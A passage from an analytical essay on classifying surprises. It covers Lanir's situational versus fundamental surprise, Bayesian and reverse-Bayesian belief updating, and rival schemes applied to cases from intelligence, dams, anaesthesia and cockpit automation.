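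If the alarm sounds again the next day, her belief in "degraded" rises to 0.92. She might also allow for a sudden change in the system. Modirshanechi and colleagues assume that people do this, giving a small probability at each moment to the possibility that conditions have changed and they should start again from their original beliefs. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1 percent chance on any day that somebody has swapped the sensor, and that a replacement is as likely to be degraded as healthy. The first alarm then raises the probability of a swap that day from 1 percent to 2.8 percent. All of this is situational, because she already recognized every explanation as possible before the alarms sounded.

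### Why rarity is not enough

Suppose the panel also prints a random six-digit number with each alarm. The probability of an alarm with that particular number is about 1 in 53 million, similar to that of winning a lottery jackpot, and the Shannon surprise rises to nearly 26 bits. The operator's beliefs about the sensor still shift by exactly 0.82 bits, because every number is equally likely under both hypotheses. No number of extra digits would make the surprise fundamental.

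Itti and Baldi made a similar point with an example that *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the snow-screen paradox. Viewers are surprised when a television picture dissolves into random dots. Each new pattern of dots is as improbable as the last, but viewers soon stop learning anything from them. *What Makes Something Surprising?* (2022) notes that its readers had no reason to expect exactly 190 words in its abstract, but are not surprised to find them.

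People can also rate two events as differently surprising when they judge them about equally probable. Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, asked students how likely rain was the next day and how surprising it would be. Some descriptions said only that it rains one day a week. Others forecast clear, sunny weather from an approaching area of high pressure. The students gave rain about the same chance in both cases, 15 and 16 percent, but rated its surprise at 2.6 out of 7 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Maguire and colleagues conclude that surprise depends on how hard an event is to fit into one's picture of the situation. The students were rating surprise they only imagined, but their ratings do show that an event's rarity is different from how poorly it fits that picture.

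A rare event can still be a good reason to check the list of hypotheses. Suppose the operator gets five alarms in ten days. By Bayes' rule, she should now be more than 99.9 percent sure that the sensor is degraded. Yet a degraded sensor would give five or more alarms in only about one ten-day period in 600. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so one of them can get nearly all the probability even when none fits the evidence well. A sensible operator would start looking for another explanation.

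The economist Pietro Ortoleva turned this habit into a rule, which *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) summarises. A person has several sets of beliefs and uses the one she trusts most. If something happens that had less than some threshold probability under that set, she reconsiders and picks whichever set now looks best. She is still choosing among sets she already had. A rare event may make her reconsider, but the surprise can be fundamental only if she has to go beyond those sets.

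### An alarm from an unknown channel

Now suppose the panel displays "channel 7" when the operator had believed that it had only one channel. Neither "healthy" nor "degraded" assigns any probability to an alarm on channel 7. Without those probabilities, the operator can't use Bayes' rule to calculate new beliefs. The Shannon surprise is also undefined, because calculating it requires the logarithm of a probability. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019), an economist's attempt to extend Bayes' rule to such cases, starts from this problem.

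A missing probability differs from a probability of zero. Schipper points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it will not happen and would bet her entire wealth against it. An operator who has never heard of channel 7 has no view on such a bet. Ordinary updating fails in both cases, and in the zero-probability case it fails because Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

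A fundamental surprise can be an event the person thought impossible or one they never conceived of. Someone who wins a lottery without buying a ticket could have described that event beforehand, but would have called it impossible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives an example of the second form. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not conceive that one could contribute to the other. Identifying a fundamental surprise therefore requires asking both whether the person could have described the event and whether any hypothesis they held gave it a real chance.

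The alarm was at least labelled as channel 7. Without that label, the operator would have calculated a belief of 0.53 in "degraded" and sent for a new sensor. Her arithmetic would have been correct but her explanation wrong, and nothing in the calculation would have shown her the mistake. This is a numerical example of the fundamental surprise error.

Adding a hypothesis called "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all, only partly solves the problem. Suppose the operator gives it a probability of 0.05 and scales down the other two. To update on an ordinary, unlabelled alarm, she needs to know how likely an alarm would be if "something else" were true. If she says one in a thousand, the alarm lowers her belief in the catch-all to 0.3 percent. If she says one in two, the alarm raises it to 58 percent. She has no grounds for either figure, because she has not specified what the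 "something else" is. When channel 7 lights up, the catch-all is the only hypothesis left, since neither of the others allowed for it. But she still cannot tell whether channel 7 will sound again tomorrow, or what it is connected to.

Even the starting figure of 0.05 is hard to justify. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects complaints about this, including Wesley Salmon's phrase "utter intractability", but she thinks philosophers have been too quick to reject the catch-all. On her view, people who become aware of a new possibility are drawing finer distinctions within a space they already had. Channel 7 would then always have been part of "something else", and strictly speaking every event would have a place. This changes how we describe the operator's discovery, but the operator still could not have predicted anything about channel 7 before separating it from the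 rest of the catch-all.

A catch-all works better when people know from experience how often new things turn up. Schipper describes someone drawing balls from an urn who gives red a probability of one half, blue one quarter, and a colour not yet seen the remaining quarter. A green ball would be a situational surprise at most, even though green was not named, while a live mouse would be a fundamental surprise.

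### What happens to the old beliefs

Economists and philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for starting to consider possibilities one had not considered before. In Karni and Vierø's theory of it, each possible state of the world specifies the consequence of every available action. If the operator can restart the pump or leave it off, and either action can have a good or bad consequence, there are four states. Adding a third possible consequence makes nine states, and adding a third action instead makes eight. Their framework also covers the yellow fever case, in which the actions and consequences stay the same but a link between them that seemed impossible turns out to exist.

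The theory has one main rule, reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities appear, people should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones:

P(healthy) / P(degraded) = P₊(healthy) / P₊(degraded)

P stands for the beliefs before the discovery and P₊ for those after it. Suppose the operator learns that contractors sometimes leave a dummy unit where the sensor should be, and gives a probability of 0.2 to that having happened here. She must take the 0.2 from the old hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities, so "healthy" falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and "degraded" from 0.1 to 0.08, and the ratio between them stays at nine to one. The rule works like Bayes' rule in reverse, because if she later rules out the dummy, ordinary updating restores the original 0.9 and 0.1.

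Karni and Vierø say that the old model "need not be discarded", even though such a discovery falsifies it. Their theory does not require her to choose 0.2. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows what extra assumptions would determine how she divides her belief among the new states. It also mentions an experiment whose results fit the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended Karni and Vierø's theory to include discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

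Critics doubt that the old ratios should always be kept. Schipper asks why a person should keep them once the basis for them has proved defective. He thinks the rule suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones, and he shows how a less probable view can displace a favoured one. Suppose someone gives one view a probability of 90 percent and a rival 10 percent. A discovery can then extend the favoured view in ten equally plausible ways but the rival in only one. Each version of the favoured view now has 9 percent and the rival has 10, so a person who always works with the single most probable view will switch to the rival. Someone who averages over all the views will not, so the result depends on how people choose what to believe.

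Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones, and then there is no clear set of unaffected beliefs to preserve. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by dividing belief revision into two stages. People first work out how the new possibility changes what they can conceive of, then decide how to extend their beliefs to it.

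This dispute shows how to correct the test. A surprise is fundamental when the person had no hypothesis that gave the event a real chance, and when adding one forces them to reconsider beliefs they had thought settled. The dummy sensor was missing from the operator's list, but adding it did not disturb her other beliefs. With channel 7, she has to reconsider her figure of 0.1 for "degraded", because she based it on the past year's alarms and some of those may have come from another machine. If they did, the old odds of nine to one are no longer justified.

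| What the operator discovers | Was it on her list? | What happens to the old beliefs | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor has given an alarm | Yes | The odds move from nine to one on "healthy" to about even | Situational |
| Sensors can degrade through dust or through damp | Only as "degraded" | One hypothesis splits in two and the odds stay the same | Situational |
| Contractors sometimes leave a dummy unit | No | Both beliefs shrink in proportion and the odds stay the same | Situational |
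| The panel has a channel 7 | No | Past alarms may mean something else, so she must work out the odds again | Fundamental |

### Whose model?

One objection is that the classification depends on whose beliefs one examines. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, the source of the National Institute for Public Policy's definition, Bar (2025) calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 a fundamental surprise for the United States because American intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners as weapons. But Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, adds that Israel had imagined this scenario and had a code name for it, exercises, and procedures for shooting such an aircraft down.

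The same event can be a fundamental surprise for one group and a situational surprise for another. Lanir treated the 1973 war as a fundamental surprise for Israeli society. Bar calls it situational for Israeli intelligence, because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were the main focus of the intelligence service, which could use its existing capabilities once the fighting began.

Part of the dispute remains even if one looks only at the intelligence service. Bar describes situational surprises as improbable rather than impossible, but he also says that a preconception "ruled out" the attack of 1973. The analysts expected a war some years later and could describe an earlier attack but thought it unlikely, so the date was a situational surprise. The kind of war was a fundamental surprise, because the limited war that Sadat wanted seems to have had no place in their reasoning.

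Writers disagree more directly about the Hamas attack of October 2023. The article in Maarachot classes it as fundamental, while Bar calls it situational "in the guise of a fundamental surprise". He argues that Israeli intelligence knew Hamas and Hezbollah extremely well, and that its rapid recovery proved this. He classes the Houthis in Yemen as a fundamental surprise in the same war, because Israel's intelligence on them was sketchy.

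Bar also seems to use more than one criterion. He mostly asks whether the enemy or region was among an intelligence service's targets. But he counts the atomic bomb as a fundamental surprise for Japan's leaders, even though they were paying attention to the United States in 1945. They knew of the technology but thought it infeasible, which is much closer to Lanir's idea of a refuted belief.

A classification can depend on the person without being arbitrary. The same report may be news to one reader and old to another, and both can be right. Disputes become arbitrary when people don't specify whose surprise they mean, or attribute a single belief to a whole country.

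### How deep must the change go?

Another objection is that models have layers, so the two kinds of surprise differ in degree. Piermont gives an example of a fairly shallow surprise. A patient assigns a probability of one half to having disease A, and one quarter each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, one of which the tests have ruled out. He had never heard of the variants, so he had assigned no probability to this news. His old beliefs still limit his new ones. A should remain twice as likely as B, and its probability should be between one half and two thirds, depending on how common he thinks the excluded variant is.

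At the other extreme, Piermont considers evidence that cuts across every category a person had. The old beliefs then place almost no limits on the new ones, and he calls this a "paradigm shift". Most discoveries lie in between, leaving some old beliefs in place and unsettling others.

Writers who do not say how deep the change went can class a situational surprise as fundamental. Eisenberg and colleagues class Hurricane Ophelia, in October 2017, as fundamentally surprising. It took a very unusual path towards Europe, and the US National Hurricane Center's map of likely winds stopped at 60 degrees north because nobody had designed it to go further. An updated map corrected the problem 12 hours later. The mapmakers' assumption had failed, but by this account they fixed the problem by extending the map, without rethinking how hurricanes work. The surprise therefore looks situational on the corrected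 test.

In *Surprise is inevitable*, Alderson, Darken and colleagues (2022) list Hurricanes Irma, Maria and Dorian as fundamental surprises, but give "a major hurricane" as an example of a situational one. The team overlaps with Eisenberg's, so their use of the term is not independent support for it. They do not identify in their list which basic belief each storm refuted. Islanders in the Caribbean certainly knew that severe hurricanes happen, but some may have been badly wrong about how long they could be without electricity, or whether anyone outside would be able to help. Alderson and colleagues distinguish between misjudging the environment, the technology and the organisation, and applying that distinction to each storm would help.

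The objection is correct, so it makes sense to report the depth of the change along with the label, measured by how many other beliefs and decisions relied on the one that failed. The hurricane map had one such assumption and a quick remedy. An operator who discovers an unknown channel has to reconsider a year of records, and perhaps every other panel in the building. People may still disagree about cases in the middle, but they can check how much relied on the failed belief.

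### Judging after the event

The third objection is that hindsight pushes the classification towards "situational", because people usually classify a surprise once they know how it turned out, when scattered warnings look like a clear prediction. Self-interest can have the opposite effect, since an official who ignored a warning will prefer to say that nobody could have imagined what happened.

Bar's use of recovery as evidence has a related weakness. Israel's quick recovery in 2023 shows that its services knew a great deal about their enemies, but it does not show what they expected those enemies to do. An army with good files and equipment can recover quickly from an attack that proved it completely wrong about its opponent's intentions, and a town may take years to recover from an earthquake it fully expected.

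The remedy is to rely on evidence from before the event. Memoranda, risk assessments, training scenarios and budgets are dated, and nobody can revise them later without leaving traces. But people seldom write down their most basic beliefs. Someone who has never imagined that the panel might have two channels will not record that it has only one. Decisions can fill part of the gap. Israel's exercises against hijacked aircraft show that its planners took the idea seriously, and an unguarded door shows that somebody did not expect intruders. When neither documents nor decisions reveal what a person believed, the right classification is "unknown".

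### A procedure

These replies lead to four steps for classifying a surprise.

1. Name the person or group whose model is in question, and the date.
2. Find evidence from before that date of what they believed, including what they prepared for and what they left out.
3. Ask whether their model could describe the event, and whether any explanation they held gave it a real chance.
4. See what they had to change afterwards in order to explain the event, and whether this unsettled other beliefs or only added a detail.

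The steps can be tried on the near-disaster at the Oroville Dam in California in February 2017, which Eisenberg and colleagues also describe. Heavy rain had filled the reservoir, and the concrete of the main spillway cracked as soon as operators began to use it. The alternative was an emergency spillway that sent water over bare earth and had not been used in nearly five decades. Some managers, operations staff and regulators thought it would be safe, but safety engineers and emergency managers preferred to keep using the damaged main spillway. The operators kept the main spillway open at a reduced flow, and the reservoir rose until water ran over the emergency spillway and down the hillside. Within minutes geologists saw erosion that threatened to bring the slope down. The authorities ordered the largest evacuation in the state's history, and the operators opened the main spillway's gates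 further than ever before.

Eisenberg and colleagues call the erosion a fundamental surprise, but it was not one for everybody. The safety engineers had argued against relying on an untested spillway, so they presumably gave its failure a real chance. For them the surprise was situational, if it was a surprise at all. The managers who thought the spillway safe are harder to classify. A 2014 risk analysis had ignored faults in the original design, inadequate maintenance and the poor rock of the mountainside, so there is evidence from before the erosion that the official model left these out. The surprise was situational for the managers if they concluded only that this slope was weaker than they had thought, and fundamental if they concluded that their way of assessing dams could miss problems this large and went back over their other assessments.

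Whether different people using this procedure would reach the same answers has to be tested. The disagreements over 1973, 2023 and the hurricanes don't show this, because the writers used different definitions. In a fair test, several raters would work separately from the same documents, all dated before the event, and write down what the people involved believed and what they had ruled out. The raters would learn what happened only after recording their answers.

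## What other classifications of the unanticipated have been proposed?

Lanir classified surprises by how they affect a person's beliefs. Most people who have classified them since did so for practical work, such as planning for emergencies or anaesthetising children, and chose categories to suit it. Some of their schemes include distinctions that Lanir's did not, and others are mostly his two kinds under new names.

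### Threats with and without a prepared response

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorts threats by how far people can prepare a response to them. Paries and Somvang (2017) summarise his scheme in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, which wanted to learn from the 2011 Fukushima accident.

Regular threats occur often enough for people to develop a standard response. Hollnagel (2008), a safety researcher, gives the example of a medication error that affects a single patient. Irregular threats are one-off events that people could have imagined, but they are too many and too varied for anyone to write a procedure for each. Westrum's example is Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission on which an oxygen tank exploded and the crew and ground staff had to improvise a way home.

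An unexampled event is a kind of event that the people facing it have never experienced or planned for. They have to reframe the situation, which means replacing their explanation of it instead of adding facts to that explanation. Westrum's main example is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center.

Lanir would class any surprise caused by a regular or irregular threat as situational. The two kinds of threat differ largely in the cost of preparing for them. Hollnagel notes that an organisation can afford to prepare effective responses to regular threats but not to irregular ones. An operator may therefore understand an irregular threat but have no instructions for handling it.

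A 2005 NASA report on aviation emergencies, which Paries and Somvang cite, suggests that prepared responses help a great deal. According to voluntary reports from crews, they handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7 percent of the others. Paries and Somvang conclude that how disruptive an event is depends much more on whether anyone anticipated it than on how severe it is. However, these figures do not compare emergencies of equal difficulty. People write checklists for failures they understand, so an emergency without one is probably more complicated as well as less familiar.

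Westrum's top category, unexampled events, is the least clear of the three. Paries and Somvang summarize these events as "so awesome or so unexpected" that they may seem impossible, so an event could qualify by its size alone. A large asteroid strike would overwhelm any emergency service, but astronomers have studied the possibility for decades and would not have to revise their understanding of the solar system. The 2001 attack, by contrast, refuted what many people believed about hijackings.

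### What people got wrong

Paries and Somvang's own scheme classifies the unexpected by the error in people's expectations. They define the unexpected as a mismatch between expectation and perceived reality that people cannot immediately manage by understanding it or acting on it. This excludes ordinary surprises, such as a colleague arriving late. They give four reasons why something may be unexpected: people may never have thought of it, or they may have thought of it but misjudged its frequency, misjudged its magnitude, or misunderstood the mechanism that produces it.

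Some of their examples come from an earlier version by Pariès, which distinguishes between not knowing when something will happen, why it happens and what can happen. Seismologists know how earthquakes happen but cannot say when the next one will come. Doctors may recognise a disease for years without being able to explain it. At first, nobody had any idea that mad cow disease could exist. Fukushima is a case of misjudged magnitude because the plant's designers had planned for a tsunami, but not for one that high.

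Frequency and magnitude errors are usually situational, since people can correct a number and keep the rest of their model. But they can be fundamental if the number came from an unsound method that people also used for many other numbers.

The category of misunderstood mechanisms is more mixed. Pariès's "ignorance of why" covers phenomena that nobody can explain, phenomena that people could have explained with the right diagnosis, and phenomena with no identifiable cause. A missed diagnosis is normally a situational surprise, because the correct explanation was available. A phenomenon that no existing model can explain may force people to rebuild their model. Once investigators establish that a mechanism was misunderstood, they still have to find out how much of the model depended on the misunderstanding.

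Alderson and colleagues add a level called normal variation below situational surprise. It consists of events within the range generally expected in normal operation, like a losing lottery ticket. Their example is hotter or wetter weather that established climate models include. They write that if the managers of a military base faced only normal variation, existing risk-based methods might suffice.

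They also classify surprises by whether they come from the environment, the technology or the organisation. The environment may challenge a base in ways its managers never expected. The base's technology may not work as they think, perhaps because it has outlived its intended life or because decades of additions have created hidden dependencies. Or the organisation may be unable to accommodate surprises from the other two sources, for example because outsourcing has left nobody with an overview of the whole base. Suppose a base runs out of diesel for its backup generators during a storm. Its managers may have misjudged how long the roads would stay closed or how fast the generators burn fuel, or left it unclear who should order more.

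The organisational source differs in kind from the other two, which are mistaken beliefs about things such as a storm or a generator. It is a weakness in the organisation, an inability to cope that its managers may or may not know about. By this definition, almost every surprise that does serious harm has an organisational source.

### What anaesthetists had thought of beforehand

In *Coping with Uncertainty. Resilient Decisions in Anaesthesia*, a chapter of *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, Cuvelier and Falzon took their categories from practitioners. They studied 22 near misses in a children's anaesthesia service at a French hospital, using the critical-incident technique, in which people describe particular events they remember.

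The cases fell into two groups. In a "potential" situation, the anaesthetist had imagined the problem before the operation and was unsure only whether or when it would occur. In an "unthought-of" situation, the anaesthetist had not imagined the problem. Cuvelier and Falzon found that the way anaesthetists handled a disturbance depended mainly on whether they had anticipated it, and less on how frequent or complex it was. This agrees with NASA's figures, but the study covers only 22 recalled cases, and a doctor whose case nearly went wrong has some reason to remember it as unforeseeable.

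In a second study, *Resilience As Resource-based Design Of Anticipated Situations*, Cuvelier and Falzon looked at how anaesthetists decide what to be ready for. They gave 20 anaesthetists from two hospitals the same two cases on paper and asked them to think aloud as they planned. One case was a common hernia operation on a six-month-old born prematurely, and the other an operation on the fused fingers or toes of a two-year-old with a rare disease.

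Most of the anaesthetists kept several techniques open, and they disagreed about some of them even in the common case. When explaining their main decision, they mentioned risks to the patient 60 times in the common case and 38 times in the complex one. They mentioned available resources, mostly their own skills and those of their colleagues, 28 and 32 times respectively. An anaesthetist might reject a sound technique because the colleague likely to be on duty had not mastered it. Cuvelier and Falzon use the term "envelope" for the set of situations that a team has prepared for, and its limits depend on the team as well as the patient.

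A third study confronted teams in a simulator with an event they had not foreseen. Cuvelier (2012), in *Da gestão de riscos à gestão dos recursos da atividade*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, describes three kinds of response. "Determined" teams stabilised the child and quickly brought the longer-term danger under control. "Cautious" teams also stabilised the child, but then waited more than five minutes before the second step. "Overwhelmed" teams took more than nine minutes to stabilise the child, who in reality would have died. *Managing unforeseen events in anesthesia* interprets these patterns as a collective trade-off between understanding the problem and acting on it. The cautious teams' success suggests that teams can delay reaching a full understanding for several minutes if the patient is stable.

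Paries and Somvang treat the anaesthetists' two categories as equivalent to Lanir's, but the match is imperfect. Cuvelier and Falzon's chapter describes unthought-of situations as unthinkable for the anaesthetist at the time, whereas Cuvelier's summary requires only that the team had not imagined the event for this operation. A rare drug reaction that appears in every textbook could be unthought-of in that weaker sense. The surprise would end as soon as somebody named the reaction, and everything the team believed about anaesthesia would still be true. The event would therefore be situational even though it lay outside the team's envelope.

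### The event and its course

In the working paper *Clues, Cues and Complexity*, management researchers Cunha, Kamoche and Clegg distinguish the issue (what happens) from the process (how it unfolds). Each can be expected or unexpected, which gives four combinations. The working paper preceded their article *Surprises in management and organization* (2006).

When both the issue and its course are expected, the event is predictable. Programmers foresaw the Y2K bug, for example, in which computers that stored years as two digits would misread the year 2000. In a "surprising process", an expected issue takes an unexpected course. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985 to shake up the American market for sugared colas, and its chief executive said afterwards that it had done so, "albeit not in the way we had planned."

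A "surprising issue" is unexpected but has predictable consequences. In one example, an entrepreneur struggling to recruit engineers described the new firm as people-oriented because one candidate wanted that kind of company. The candidate joined and repeated the description to other recruits, and the firm developed a people-oriented culture.

When both the issue and the process are unexpected, people face a "crisis of sensemaking", in which they no longer know how to interpret what is going on. For example, Honda planned to sell large motorcycles in the United States, and its staff used the company's small 50cc bikes only for errands around Los Angeles. The small bikes attracted attention, but Honda feared that they would harm its image in a "heavily macho market". After the large bikes began to break down, Honda let the small ones go on sale, and the retailers who wanted them turned out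 to be sporting goods shops, not motorcycle dealers.

Honda's managers had to revise what they believed about their customers, so this case is close to a fundamental surprise. But an event can be unexpected in both respects without refuting any important belief, so the number of unexpected features does not measure how deep the surprise is. For example, a fire may start in a storeroom where nobody expected one and spread through a door that somebody had wedged open, and the fire brigade will still understand every part of it.

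The surprising process is the most useful category for people who run machines. When an event begins in a familiar way, people tend to respond as they usually do, and they may continue with that response after the event has taken a different course, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

The other mixed cell adds less. Eight to Late's *Organisational surprise and its relevance to project management*, a blog post that applies the grid, recommends conventional planning for predictable events and joint problem-solving for crises of sensemaking. For both mixed cells, it recommends leaving the matter to the people closest to the problem, so a manager who followed this advice would not need to tell the two apart.

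### Surprises that take years

All these schemes work best for events that happen on a particular day. *Surprises, Fast and Slow* (Shorrock, 2022), an editorial in an aviation safety magazine, adds speed as a separate dimension. The "roots" of a surprise are the conditions that produce it, and its "shoots" are the signs people can observe. In an in-flight medical emergency, both usually develop within minutes. In other cases the roots develop slowly but the shoots appear quickly, as when years of training cuts or conflicting policies suddenly affect a crew.

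In a slow surprise, both develop over weeks, months or years. Shorrock's example is a surgical checklist that the World Health Organization designed in 2006 to make sure teams carried out critical tasks before an operation. Anaesthetists and nurses mostly supported it, but consultant surgeons were not convinced. Its use varied hugely, and for many teams it became an administrative task. The designers had expected the checklist to change how teams worked, and they could only have discovered gradually that it had not.

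Shorrock writes that in such cases the mismatch is "revealed or accepted slowly". It is revealed slowly if the evidence takes years to accumulate, and accepted slowly if the evidence is already there but people explain it away one piece at a time, as Webster did with the signs of his wife's affair. Slow acceptance suggests that the surprise is fundamental, because people seldom need years to accept a missing fact that leaves their beliefs intact.

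Ecologists have studied surprises of this kind for longer than safety researchers have. Filbee-Dexter, Pittman and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological surprise*, mention managers who protect an area of sea expecting its coral reef to recover, and then see no change. Because the surprise is that nothing happens, the managers have no incident to investigate and must decide for themselves how many years without recovery would prove them wrong.

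Filbee-Dexter and colleagues also distinguish underlying drivers, which may weaken an ecosystem for decades, from proximate causes, such as the storm that triggers its collapse. They observe that people tend to blame the proximate cause because people focus on the recent past. Accident investigators do something similar when they blame the last person to touch the controls.

They represent the size of a surprise as the gap between what people expected and what they observed, rather than sorting surprises into types. This suits gradual change because researchers can track the gap from year to year. However, the gap doesn't measure how deeply a surprise challenges existing theories. A very large algal bloom with a familiar cause would leave a bigger gap than a faint trace of some unknown process, even though the trace might require ecologists to revise their theories far more.

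### "Unknown unknowns" and "black swans"

Most people who discuss the unforeseen speak of "unknown unknowns" or "black swans" rather than using Lanir's terms or any of these. An unknown unknown is something that people do not know they do not know. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrase famous in 2002. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" in a 2007 book. He uses it for an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks explicable and predictable once it has happened.

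Discussions of unanticipated events often conflate three properties that can occur separately: rarity, large impact, and being inconceivable to the people surprised. A lottery jackpot is rare and has a large impact, but everyone who buys a ticket has imagined winning it. Winning ten dollars without a ticket has little impact, but it refutes the belief that winning requires a ticket. The altered file permissions in the hospital studied by Wears and Webb were inconceivable to the IT department, but the trouble they caused was not bad luck, because they would have blocked any attempt to restart the system.

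A black swan must have an extreme impact, so the term excludes small fundamental surprises, which people can learn from with the least harm. "Unknown unknown" is a cleaner term because it doesn't imply anything about rarity or impact. But it covers both discoveries that unsettle other beliefs and discoveries that only add an item to a list, such as a dummy unit that a contractor might leave in place of a sensor.

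In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein finds three senses of "unexampled" in probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of listing a plant's possible accidents and estimating the likelihood and harm of each. An event may be unexampled because nobody had thought of it, as with the 2001 hijackings. It may be an unusual combination of familiar things, as at Three Mile Island. Or analysts may have thought of it but assigned it such a low probability that they gave it little attention.

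In the last sense, somebody knew the event was possible but chose a point on a curve of probability against harm and accepted the risk of everything beyond it. *Surprise Theory*, a paper on infrastructure, describes a similar choice by builders, who follow risk-based standards because some extreme loads are impossible or uneconomical to protect against. If such a load occurs, the builders may have to reconsider that choice, but they need to revise their understanding of the structure only if it fails in a way they had not predicted.

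Epstein also gives a reason why rarity and inconceivability so often occur together. In the early 1990s he was assessing the software for the space shuttle's main engines, and a colleague, Herbert Hecht, told him to look closely at the code that seldom ran. Hecht had found that in well-tested software the rarely used parts fail more often when they do run, and that failures from rare conditions have worse consequences. Testers remove the faults they think of and those that appear in ordinary use, so the faults that remain are likely to be both rare and unimagined. Epstein believes the same holds for nuclear plants and chemical works, which is plausible, although Hecht's evidence came from software.

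The terms vary even within one author's work. When Epstein revised the slides of his 2006 talk as *Unforeseen Events, Resilience, and PRA* (2011), he changed "unexampled" to "unforeseen" throughout and replaced the example of a wildfire with a hydrogen explosion at Fukushima.

### One failure in every scheme

Suppose a network card fails in the computer that controls the pumps at a water treatment works, and the computer goes down. The engineers replace the card within the hour, but the computer will not restart because of an undocumented software module that a contractor left on it years earlier, after an abandoned project. The emergency plan allowed for one shift of manual operation, but the operators run the pumps by hand for three days and the town keeps its water.

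This example simplifies the hospital failure and moves it to a control system. The operators had always known the computer could fail. The engineers believed their records listed everything on it.

| Scheme | Question | Where the failure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Lanir | Do basic beliefs survive? | Situational for the operators. Fundamental for the engineers, who have to doubt all their records. |
| Westrum | Can people prepare a response? | The broken card is a regular threat. The blocked restart is irregular, because people could have imagined it but had no procedure for it. |
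| Paries and Somvang | What was wrong with the expectation? | Timing for the broken card, magnitude for the three-day outage, mechanism for the blocked restart. Nobody had thought of the module. |
| Alderson and colleagues, levels | How far was it from normal expectation? | The broken card is normal variation if cards fail at about the usual rate. The rest is as for Lanir. |
| Alderson and colleagues, sources | Where did the surprise originate? | In the technology, and in an organisation that let contractors leave things unrecorded. |
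| Cuvelier and Falzon | Had practitioners imagined it beforehand? | The loss of the computer was a potential situation. The blocked restart was unthought-of. |
| Cunha and colleagues | Was the issue or the process unexpected? | A surprising process, since an expected breakdown took an unexpected course. |
| Shorrock | How fast did it develop and show? | Slow roots and fast shoots. |
| Unknown unknown | Did people know that they did not know? | The module was one. The loss of the computer was not. |
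| Black swan | Was it unexpected and extreme in its impact? | No, because the impact was modest. |

Much of the apparent disagreement in the table arises because the failure consists of several events: a card broke, a restart failed, an outage lasted three days and somebody found a module. Two people who label the failure differently may have different events in mind. Other rows leave room for real dispute, and there is no more reason to assume that independent raters would agree on these categories than on Lanir's.

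### Which distinctions change what people do?

The operators at the water works need to know whether a prepared response fits their situation. Westrum's distinction between regular and irregular threats, the anaesthetists' envelope and the idea of a surprising process all help with this. When the second restart fails, the operators should stop waiting for the computer and organise shifts to run the pumps by hand. They can do this without first knowing whether anyone's basic beliefs are wrong, just as the cautious teams in the simulator stabilised the child without a full explanation.

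For a designer, Paries and Somvang's four reasons are the most useful because each points to a different repair. If cards break more often than expected, the works needs more spares. If outages last longer than expected, it needs enough people to run the pumps by hand for days. If a mechanism was misunderstood, someone needs to investigate what blocked the restart. If nobody had thought of a component, that is a reason to search the other computers for others like it, and to keep a way of running the works without any computers. Alderson and colleagues' sources help the designer avoid stopping too early, because a new computer would solve the technological problem but the next contractor could recreate it within a month.

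Regulators can use some distinctions that matter little in the control room. They can reasonably demand a written procedure for every regular threat, but demanding one for every irregular threat would produce more manuals than anyone could learn. After an accident that analysts had listed but dismissed as too improbable, the regulator should ask who set the threshold and on what evidence. Regulators are also well placed to catch slow surprises, since they can compare many plants over many years. They can require a company to state in advance what it expects a new system to achieve, and then hold it to a date for checking the results.

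Several of the terms mostly rename Lanir's pair. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues mention that Schneider and others distinguish "imaginable" surprises, which depart from what some community expects, from "strict" ones, which are truly unforeseen. A crisis of sensemaking is close to a fundamental surprise as an organisation experiences it. "Unknown unknown" restates one of Lanir's four differences, that people cannot say in advance what to watch for. "Black swan" is less useful than a synonym because its definition includes impact, which has no bearing on whether anyone's model was wrong.

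Lanir's own distinction matters most after the emergency, when the works has to decide how far to take its repairs. The engineers can delete the module in an afternoon, but whether they keep trusting the records for every other computer on the site depends on how they see the module. They may regard it as one missing entry or as proof that their way of keeping records does not work.

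## Which kind of surprise has conventional automation given its operators?

Most automation surprises for airline pilots are situational. The autopilot is in a setting that the pilot has forgotten or never noticed, and checking the right display explains what happened. A smaller number are fundamental surprises, which expose a mistaken belief about what the automation can do or how it carries out an instruction. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were fundamental surprises for their crews.

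Much of the evidence comes from pilots because researchers have questioned them since the 1980s, when airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft. These aircraft show flight data on computer screens instead of dials, and their computers can steer from shortly after takeoff until the landing roll.

### What pilots report

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Another paper by Wiener, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, notes that the equipment worked "as advertised" and very reliably. Breakdowns therefore cannot explain most of the surprises.

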